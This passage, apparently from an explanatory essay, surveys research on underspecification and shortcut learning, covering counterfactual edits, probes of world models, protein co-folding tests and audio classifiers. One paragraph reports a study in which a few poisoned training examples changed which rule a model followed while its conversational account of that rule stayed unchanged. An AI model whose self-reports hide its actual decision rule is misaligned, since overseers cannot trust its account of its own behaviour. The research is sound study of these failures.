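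The evidence is stronger in some experiments than in others. Among copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, performance varied more than chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types examined. In the photograph experiment, pixelation lowered the copies' scores by about 56 points on average, while the copies differed from one another by only a few points, so most of the drop was common to all of them.

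D'Amour and colleagues call a failure "structural" if using the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. In the previous section's hospital example, following the marker scored ten points higher than following the true sign, so we would expect every copy to learn it. In underspecification, a better rule would score just as well, but the training procedure may not find it. Developers can therefore require the better rule without losing accuracy on familiar data. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), which deliberately trains models to score alike on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere, concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent.

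### Newer models

The problem persists in recent results. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training still scores 84.61% (±0.19) on MNLI but 9.53% (±9.78) on HANS's misleading shared-word pairs. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), the more recent Llama 3.1 8B scores 91.7% on MNLI but 42.3% on the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow. The Llama result comes from a single model, so it shows that the weakness persists but not whether it varies between copies.

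Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, varying only the random start and the order of the data. They then taught each network to compute the angle between two lines that connect cities. In each training problem, all the cities were in the Americas or all were outside them. The median network was 89% accurate on new problems of this kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on problems that mixed the two groups. Networks that did poorly on the mixed problems often did as well on the familiar kind as networks that did better on the mixed ones.

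The networks' losses before the new task were all within 5% of each other. Networks with lower loss did somewhat better on the mixed problems, but loss was little use for choosing a network because only 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the best 15. Yang and Park also found differences between copies of Pythia, a family of small language models. After training on invented facts, ten copies of the 410-million-weight version scored between 30% and 54% on questions that required combining two facts.

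In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion weights to choose a ship for a trading run. In all 8,192 training examples, the most profitable choice was also the one that a fictional charter required, so no test made of similar cases could have shown which of the two rules a model followed. The researchers had previously trained one copy of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. When they wrote new cases in which the rules conflicted, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained copy chose profit 92% of the time.

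*PolyPythias* (2025), however, compares ten copies of Pythia at each of five sizes and finds training largely stable, with some exceptions. Part of the variation in other studies may also be noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on another task and found a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but estimated only 0.21 points on the whole distribution. Noise of this size cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it is a good reason to ignore small differences between copies.

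Larger models may vary less on any given task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the random start. The share that succeeded grew with size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) predicts the same split near the size at which a skill first appears. Training a leading model even ten times would be extremely expensive, and Yang and Park say it is unknown whether their result holds for models that large.

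### Making the deciding case

Testers can make their own cases, whereas the second premise limits them to those they can collect. The HANS pairs and the ships with conflicting rules are cases made for testing. Pfungst had also made a test case for the horse by staying bent over after it had tapped the right answer.

A patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy person would show that the network relies on posture rather than signs of disease. By assumption, the cases that testers collect include no such patient. Oh and Jin describe two ways to get one. A tester can add signs of disease to an image while keeping the posture fixed, or look for a ward where staff position every patient identically. The tester therefore has to know what the disease looks like in an X-ray, or where illness and posture are not linked.

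Oh and Jin count this as support for their view, because the knowledge does not come from the model's test record. But it is knowledge of medicine and hospitals, which a tester can have without understanding anything about the network's internals. The argument therefore shows only that people must know something about a model's subject to judge the model, not that they must look inside it.

D'Amour and colleagues found that a copy's result on one stress test usually did little to predict its result on another, unless both tests targeted the same weakness. So a tester needs a separate set of test cases for each rival feature, and can only make them for the features that come to mind.

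### Finding rare disagreements

The third premise requires two features to agree in every case, but real features seldom do. In the hospital example, the marker and the true sign disagree on 18.5% of X-rays even at the training hospitals. The average score doesn't show which feature the network followed, but a tester who looked only at those X-rays would soon see.

Suppose that posture and disease point to different answers in only 1 case in 1,000. A test of 10,000 cases will contain about 10 such cases, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. Together they can change the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice when the margin of error is 1.4 points. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take nearly 2 million cases. But if the tester looks at those 10 cases separately and the network follows posture in all of them, that is strong evidence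 that it relies on posture. A network that followed posture and disease equally often would do this only about 1 time in 1,000.

The tester can pick out those ten only by already suspecting posture. It partly helps to train several copies of the model and examine the cases on which they disagree. Pairs of McCoy and colleagues' copies gave different answers to 6.9% of the MNLI examples, or about 680. Someone still has to work out what these cases have in common, and a shortcut that every copy shares produces no disagreement. All 100 copies got the same 526 examples wrong. Some of those had doubtful labels, but others were cases in the ordinary test set that could separate the rules, because the two sentences shared many words and the second did not follow from the first.

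Rare exceptions in the training data can also change which rule a model follows. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ship examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter-trained copy followed the charter in 13% of the conflicting cases, down from 90%. In ordinary conversation, its answers about the charter were about as accurate and supportive as before, so asking the model about its rule would have been misleading.

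### Models that are always right

Oh and Jin accept that perfect predictors are a problem only for some purposes. A harbour master can use either tide program, but the difference between them matters to someone who wants to learn from the program what causes tides.

One reply is to build the known causes into the model, so that it cannot work in any other way. Oh and Jin answer that the modeller, not the model, then supplied the causal claim. They add that the constraint fixes only the main steps and how they connect, so the model may still carry out each step quite differently from nature. Both points seem right, but such constraints can still prevent shortcuts, as Oh and Jin agree. For example, a network that must base its diagnosis on signs in the lungs cannot use posture instead.

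Nobody can check a model on every possible input, so a model that seems perfect may fail on inputs nobody has tried. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found programs that took the same actions in a simulated environment while relying on different features. When the environment changed, combining the programs gave better results than any single one. This means the programs did not all act the same way in the changed environment, since combining programs that act identically makes no difference.

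Internal differences can also matter if someone trains the model further. Yang and Park took a network that did badly on the mixed city problems and trained it to imitate the outputs of one that did well. The two networks' agreement on next tokens rose from 81% to 83–84%, but after learning the new task the first network still got only about 7% of the mixed problems right. When Yang and Park trained it to copy the good network's activations instead, it got about 28% right. This suggests that two models can behave much alike and still learn different things from the same further training, though it is not a true example of Oh and Jin's third case because the outputs were never identical.

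### What survives the objections

Testing cannot show which rule a model follows if the rival features agree in every case that testers can collect or make. This must be rare. More often, a case that would separate the features exists or could be made, but nobody has thought of the rival feature. A hospital that doesn't suspect that its model relies on posture has no reason to test it on sick patients in postures typical of healthy ones, and a high average score would not show that such a test is needed.

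A test result applies only to the model that was tested. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a single stress test gives information about one trained copy, not about the design or the training method. Even versions saved at different points in one model's training can differ. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same further training on insecure computer code made some saved versions more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. A hospital that stress-tests one copy of a network and later installs a retrained one has to repeat the tests, even if both have the same held-out score.

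How much it matters which rule a model follows depends on the cases it will be used on. If posture and disease always go together, a network that relies on posture will never make a mistake by doing so, and the argument is no objection to the view that a good record justifies relying on a model. But if the hospital changes how it positions its patients, the network could start to fail, and no one could have seen this coming from its earlier results.

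## Changing the input to find which pattern a model uses

If a hospital suspects that its model relies on posture or on a marker, it can change that feature in X-rays it already has and check whether the model's answers change. It doesn't have to wait for a patient whose X-ray would settle the question. Changing one feature of an input while keeping the rest fixed, as in the marker swap on the COVID-19 X-rays, is called a counterfactual edit.

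### The edit as an experiment

The tester names a feature and changes it in a set of inputs. Any alteration can disturb a network, so the tester also makes a control edit of the same size elsewhere in each input, then compares how often the two edits change the output:

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{ f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ) } − (1/n) Σᵢ 1{ f(xᵢ″) ≠ f(xᵢ) }

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of the n inputs, xᵢ′ is that input with the feature changed, and xᵢ″ is that input after the control edit. Each bracket equals 1 if the output changed and 0 otherwise.

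Suppose a hospital takes 200 X-rays that its model labels "pneumonia". Replacing the marker changes the answer for 70 of them, and replacing a random patch of the same size changes it for 10. The effect is 70/200 − 10/200 = 0.30. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester counts the images whose answer changed in only one of the two tests. Six changed in both, which leaves 64 that changed only with the marker and 4 that changed only with the patch. If the marker mattered no more than any other patch, these 68 images would split roughly evenly, and a split of 64 to 4 would practically never happen.

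The 130 answers that survived the marker edit don't show that the model ignored the marker on those images. An image may contain enough other evidence to keep the answer the same. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can detect these smaller effects by measuring

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

which is the change in the probability that the model gives to an answer y.

Replacing a marker doesn't change the right answer, so any change in the output is a fault. Other edits should change the output. If a tester erases every sign of disease from an image of the lungs and the model still answers "pneumonia", it is basing its answer on something else.

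Researchers first made such tests by hand. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which people make small changes to existing test examples, usually so that the right answer changes. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published the same year, generates test sentences from templates. For instance, it can put different names into a review to check whether the model's output stays the same. *UNMASK* describes templates as effective for targeted tests but brittle. People also have to think of the features to test.

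### Features proposed by a language model

*UNMASK* automates this work for text classifiers. One of its tests uses the sentence pairs from MNLI, which have three possible answers: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pipeline has six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads 5,000 pairs in small batches, without the right answers, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns yes or no, for instance "the sentences share more than two words".
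2. The pipeline removes duplicates, and a second language model checks that the code matches the description. This reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. A statistical test checks whether each pattern predicts one of the three answers, first on 70% of the pairs and then on the other 30%. The ten best patterns go forward.
4. The pipeline looks at pairs that contain the pattern but have a different right answer, and checks whether the classifier gives the predicted answer there unusually often.
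5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern but keep the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second model labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer.
6. The classifier processes both versions. If Δp for the predicted answer averages below −3 percentage points and chance is an unlikely explanation, the classifier counts as relying on the pattern.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. Removing the shared words lowered the probability it gave to "follows" by 15 points on average, and removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 8. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, relied on only six. One pattern combined a word like "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. Removing it lowered BERT's probability for "contradicts" by 7 points but barely changed RoBERTa's. Both classifiers had learned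 the task from the same pairs, so nobody could have found this difference by studying those pairs.

The pattern most strongly linked to an answer failed the test for both classifiers. The odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when the first sentence contains a word like "always" and the second a word like "never". *UNMASK* concludes that a strong pattern in the data need not become a shortcut. That may be true, but this pattern was tested on only 27 pairs. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns that passed, so this one might also have passed with more pairs.

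A more serious weakness is that the pipeline makes no control edits, so part of each fall might come from the rewriting itself. Two results suggest that this part is small. Some of the edits that changed BERT's output did not change RoBERTa's. When the pipeline removed words such as "excellent" and "terrible" from film reviews but kept the reviewer's opinion, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average.

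Faulty edits are a harder explanation to rule out. A person who checked 50 of the rewritten MNLI pairs found, on a strict count, that the right answer had changed in five, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the right answer and the classifier responds correctly, its average probability can fall by up to ten points even if it uses no shortcut, and half of the measured falls were smaller than that.

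Retraining provides separate evidence that at least some of the patterns were real shortcuts. BERT scored 52.4% on HANS, the sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading, and 65.0% after further training designed to reduce its reliance on them. It is less clear that finding the patterns required a language model. With a slightly different retraining method, patterns from simple word statistics gave 60.5% in a single run, while the pipeline's patterns averaged 63.8%, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

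For classifiers that detect toxic online comments, the language model was more clearly useful. The ten words with the strongest statistical link to toxicity were all insults, whereas the pipeline also showed that mentions of religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation affected the classifiers' output. Still, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, a fall of 67 points for BERT. This pattern is hardly spurious, because an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Edits can show which patterns a classifier uses, but people still have to judge whether those patterns are spurious.

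### Shortcuts in sound recordings

A program can delete a word from a sentence and confirm that it is gone, but sounds in a recording are harder to separate. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts in Temporal Explanations*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) therefore first look for the moments that affect a model's output and then work out what those moments contain.

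One method divides each recording into slices of a tenth of a second, silences different combinations of slices, and measures how the model's output changes. It then keeps the most influential tenth of the recording and silences the rest. Six models that can put audio into words describe 30 of these clips per class. A language model condenses each model's descriptions into a list of five recurring sounds, and a sound counts only if it appears in at least three of the six lists.

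To test this, the researchers gave classifiers a possible shortcut by training them on clips in which each target sound always came with another sound, such as laughter with applause. Each score below is the mean of the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without | Sounds named by the pipeline |
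|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The dog classifier did just as well without the clock, so it had not learned the shortcut. The other four classifiers had learned theirs, and the pipeline clearly named three of them. For the birds it produced only "continuous sound", and someone would have to listen to the clips to recognise this as wind. Wind can last for a whole recording, which may make it hard to isolate by silencing short slices.

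The pipeline did not falsely report any of the planted sounds. It did not report the clock, and it reported no companion sound for five comparison classifiers trained without the planted sounds. But it reported "beep" and "explosion" for the applause comparison classifier. Bolaños and colleagues think the explosion was misheard applause and the beep was music cut short, since half of the clips they examined contained music. The classifier may have used the music, but they did not test this by removing it.

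### A readable stand-in for a closed model

Another way to find candidate patterns is to search a different model. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) studied a closed network that labels street photographs "car" or "no car", using the network's training data and outputs but not its internals.

The researchers trained a stand-in called a BagNet on the same data. A BagNet scores each small patch of an image separately (here, 17 by 17 pixels) and averages the scores, which shows how much each patch contributed. It was almost as accurate as the closed network (97.0% against 97.5%). The researchers picked out patches that showed no part of a car, such as rubbish bins and a kerb, but had "car" scores in the top 1%. They then copied each patch to 198 positions in its photograph, one at a time, and counted how often the closed network switched to "car".

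It did so in about 21 positions on average, compared with about 12 for a random patch without a car. The researchers also tested how much the pasted edges mattered. Replacing each shortcut patch with its average colour gave about 8 positions, and shuffling its pixels gave about 5. Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from what the patch shows. But a random patch had more than half the effect of a chosen one, so using the stand-in to choose the patch explains less than half of the effect.

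This test still treats the closed network as a black box, because the researchers interpret only the stand-in. It can reveal only patterns that both models use. A BagNet cannot use the layout of a whole street, so the test cannot show whether the closed network does.

### Proteins that should no longer bind

Edits can also test whether a model has learned the science behind its predictions. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (slightly more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms) of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier model. AlphaFold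 3 may have learned how atoms attract and repel each other, or it may recognise the type of protein and put the ligand where ligands usually bind in that type.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried to distinguish between these explanations with edits that should drive the ligand out. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, which carries energy in cells. They replaced the eleven amino acids that touch the ATP and ran the models AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the altered protein. To get correct answers for comparison, they simulated the forces between the atoms and estimated how often the ATP would be in the pocket.

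| The eleven amino acids become | ATP in the pocket, simulated | Where the models put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| (no change) | 61% | In the pocket |
| Glycine, which is tiny and removes most contacts | 42% | In the pocket |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the space | 0% | Two leave it fully inside, two shift it but keep it near |
| Amino acids of very different size and polarity | 0% | In the pocket |

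The glycine edit is weak evidence because ATP was still bound 42% of the time in simulation. The other two edits are much stronger evidence, and some of the predictions for them had overlapping atoms.

The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised that structure. But three of the four models also kept the ligand in place after all three edits to a MEK1 structure that was in none of their training data. The fourth had failed even without edits.

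The researchers then applied the edits to 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly before the edits stayed where they were. But among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the edits reduced the share with the ligand in its original position from 78% to between 42% and 52%. The researchers simulated only a few cases, so nobody knows how many of these ligands should have moved.

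Edits to the ligand gave mixed results. Adding methyl groups (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) to glucose makes it bind less strongly to a protein that normally binds it. Chai-1 placed the glucose outside its pocket after the first methyl group was added, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. In their own simulations, however, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. By that standard, Chai-1 moved the glucose out too early. Boltz-1's predictions hardly changed, and still placed the glucose near the pocket after every possible methyl group had been added.

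In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), one reviewer pointed out that developers designed these models for pairs that do bind, so it is unsurprising that they cannot recognise pairs that don't. Another argued that users would have had a warning, because confidence scores fell below 90 after the edits. The researchers replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 unedited predictions score above 90, although about 80% are correct, and that ligands stayed in place at every confidence level.

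A plausible explanation for the failure is that the edit changes much less of the input than it seems to. Most co-folding models look up a protein's relatives in a database and use them as extra input, and a protein with eleven altered amino acids still has the same relatives. Masters and colleagues accept this explanation, but told the reviewers that Chai-1 has the same problem even though it does not use relatives.

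Nobody has checked in a laboratory that the altered proteins fail to bind, so the right answers depend on the simulations. In Wagen's (2025) dialogue *What Achilles Said to the Tortoise About Binding-Affinity Prediction*, a character who finds the results unsurprising later objects that physics-based simulations also make many questionable assumptions. The researchers' replies to the reviewers give this objection some support, because they describe two quicker physical calculations that disagreed with the simulations. One rated the pocket full of phenylalanine as a better fit for ATP than the natural pocket. The simulations are more rigorous, but knowing that takes expertise in the field.

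Later studies partly fill the gap. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered 200 proteins, choosing changes that should be as disruptive as possible. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold after they had replaced 40% of the amino acids. It also mostly predicted the original fold for 15 proteins with particular amino acid changes that do alter their shape in laboratory experiments, so the expected answer in those cases comes from experimental evidence.

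ESMFold, which does not look up related sequences, began to change its predictions much sooner than AlphaFold 3. This fits the explanation that the related sequences keep AlphaFold 3's predictions from changing. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with measured changes in shape and reports limited accuracy for both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, especially for the most disruptive mutations.

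### When edits mislead

The protein edits created inputs unlike those the models had trained on, so a model could fail on a pocket lined with phenylalanine and still predict every natural protein correctly. Structures from an earlier version, AlphaFold 2, have been useful for finding drugs. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes searches in which these structures led to about as many new ligands, of about the same quality, as structures measured in the laboratory.

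People who design new proteins, though, routinely work with altered proteins. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) warns that designers who rank their designs with structure predictors often give high ranks to ones that do not work.

An edit may also change more than one thing at once. In *UNMASK*, a single rewrite of an MNLI pair whose second sentence began "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" removed four of the ten patterns, so a change in the classifier's output could be due to any of them. In the toxic comments, removing frequent use of "you" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 40 points, but those edits could also remove insults. When the researchers required each edit to remove one pattern and leave the others, nine of the ten patterns still had a clear effect on BERT, but exclamations no longer did.

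A control edit measures only the disturbance that any edit would cause, so it does not solve this problem. Each methyl group on the glucose prevents a hydrogen bond and also makes the molecule bigger. A model that moves the glucose may be responding to the molecule's size alone, and a methyl group elsewhere on it would not reveal this. The tester needs another edit that changes the size without affecting the hydrogen bonds.

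Automated methods can also miss features, because each can find only certain kinds. The rules in *UNMASK* can count words and compare lengths but cannot express a topic or a style. *UNMASK* also searched pairs of chatbot answers for surface patterns that separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. In one group of pairs, none of the 95 candidate patterns separated the two, and it was unclear whether no such pattern existed or the rules could not express it. A hospital that used a BagNet to look for shortcuts in its X-ray model might find the marker, but it would probably miss the patient's posture, which does not fit in a patch 17 pixels wide.

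## Training a model further to find what it has learned

Editing an input shows whether a model responds to one particular feature, and somebody has to think of that feature first. This makes it a poor way to find out whether the model has learned the whole structure behind its data, such as the rules of a game or the law that governs the planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing this by training the model a little further on new tasks and looking at how it generalises from the few examples it gets.

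The idea comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton's laws give the same positions and also the force on the planet, which Kepler's ellipses alone do not provide. If a network trained on orbits has learned something like Newton's laws, a few examples of forces should be enough for it to predict other forces.

### Maps of Manhattan

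An earlier set of tests involved no further training of the model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". Nearly 100% of the moves the networks predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes from a network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

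A network can predict legal moves without representing the board accurately. In Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns, and a column is a legal choice until it is full. In a variant where each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

The researchers therefore used two stricter tests. In the compression test, the network should allow the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. In the distinction test, it should allow some continuations after one route but not the other if the routes lead to different places. A network trained on random routes scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression, and the shortest-route network scored 0.10 on compression.

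They also drew the street map implied by the random-route network's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the network's map.

These faults mattered when a driver had to leave the planned route. After the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 8%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes almost every time.

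Both tests need a cut-off, because a network gives every move at least a small probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends their approach with a method that does not need a cut-off.

### Two measures of inductive bias

The 2024 tests examine a finished model on the task it was trained for. The 2025 method, called an inductive bias probe, trains the model further and examines how it learns. Despite its name, the probe does not read the network's activations.

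A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another, and it affects which new tasks the learner is good at. Roughly, under Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996), all learners perform equally well on average across every rule that could have produced the data, so each can be good at only some kinds of rule.

To test for a particular bias, the tester needs a postulated world model, a proposal for the structure behind the data. It consists of a set of states and a mapping φ that assigns a state to every input. In a board game, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board. The procedure for yes-or-no tasks is as follows:

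1. Give each state the value 0 or 1 at random.
2. Label a small set of inputs with the values of their states, and train a copy of the model on them.
3. Record the copy's answers to other inputs.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with new random values.

If the model has the right bias, inputs in the same state should get the same answer, whichever values the tester chose. Inputs in different states should often get different answers. The two measures are

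R-IB = E[ 1{ m_D(X) = m_D(X′) } | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{ m_D(X) = m_D(X′) } | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

Here m_D is the model after training on the small dataset D, X and X′ are two inputs, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how well the model respects states, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes them.

Suppose someone starts at position 1 on a line of three positions, and each move is a step left, a step right or a pause. The table gives a model's answers for three lists of moves after training on four different datasets.

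| Moves | Position | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two lists end at position 2, and their answers match for three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. The third list ends at position 3. Its answers match those of the first list twice and those of the second list three times. That is 5 matches out of 8, so D-IB is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

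A model that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so the tester needs both. Even a perfect model would get a D-IB of only about 0.5, since two positions receive the same random value half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Planets and forces

For their main experiment, they simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens.

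The network predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is, and after 100 steps it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the state. Because the answers were now numbers, they measured how far apart the network's answers were for each pair of inputs. They compared these distances with those from an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

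They then tested forces directly. They gave the network the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and trained it to predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well with the same information, so the examples were enough for a learner that used the right state.

Finally, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated one-planet systems and two points from each of 1,000 test systems. A program searched for the formula that best reproduced the network's predictions from the planet's mass m₁, the sun's mass m₂ and the distance r. It ran on five samples of 1,000 predictions and found a different formula each time.

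| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |

The same search on the oracle's predictions found the true law in all five samples. The samples were random draws from the same test systems, so if the network had followed any simple law, even a false one, the search should have found much the same formula each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but more likely its predictions followed no simple law and the program fitted whatever pattern it could find in each sample. The result is still strong evidence that the network had not learned to predict forces by Newton's law.

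The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, instead of a heavy sun and light planets. They gave it an easier version of the probe, in which it had to fill in the rest of orbits it had partly seen. This network did poorly too, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/exp(r).

### A line of positions and the game of Othello

The researchers also tested two simpler worlds, using a transformer and four networks that read a sequence step by step while updating a memory. In one world, someone moves along a line of two to five positions, and in the other, two players place discs on a 64-square Othello board. After training, the networks' top predictions were legal 100% of the time on the five-position line and at least 99% of the time in Othello.

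The networks trained on moves did well on the probe when the line was very short, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. The table gives the scores for five positions and for Othello. Scores in brackets are for the same networks without any training on moves, which learned the small datasets from scratch.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
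|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

Training on moves made every network better at respecting positions on the line. In Othello, it made all five networks worse at distinguishing boards and did not make the transformer any better at respecting them. By these measures, a transformer trained on 20 million games had a worse bias than one that hadn't been trained on any.

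That is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. The researchers trained the same networks on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as saying which colour has more discs. The transformer that had trained on games answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that had not, and also did better on the other two tasks. It must have learned something useful about the board that the two measures did not detect.

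Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better inductive bias did better on the new tasks. They summarise the bias as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy, but without the signs. In their published scores, all three correlations are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. An untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this, but the correlations are negative even without it. So there is little reason to think that this ratio predicts how useful a model will be on a new task.

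The scores also depend on how many examples each small dataset contains. With 10 examples instead of the usual 100, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting boards and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. A single score therefore means little unless the tester compares it with another model's score under the same conditions.

### Boards with the same legal moves

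If the networks were not using the whole board, they may have been using the part that mattered in training. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so a network that only has to predict legal moves can get the next move right without telling the boards apart.

To check this, the researchers computed the distinguishing score separately for pairs of boards that allow the same moves and pairs that don't. Across the five networks, the score was between 0.46 and 0.55 for pairs that allow the same moves and between 0.61 and 0.80 for pairs that don't. The same happened on the line, where the three middle positions allow every move and the two ends do not. When the researchers trained a network to write out the whole board, its boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves.

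Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. But a study of the training process supports the researchers' interpretation. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) could read a square's contents from an Othello network's activations more accurately if the square affected which moves were legal next.

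They traced this to the loss, which directly trains the network to track only the squares that affect the next move. The network learns the other squares indirectly and less reliably, because they help to predict later moves and because it uses the same weights at every point in the game. This indirect learning may be why the transformer could count discs so well after further training.

### From Kepler to Newton

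The probe showed that the orbit network had the wrong bias but not why. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network and found that part of the problem was how it received the coordinates.

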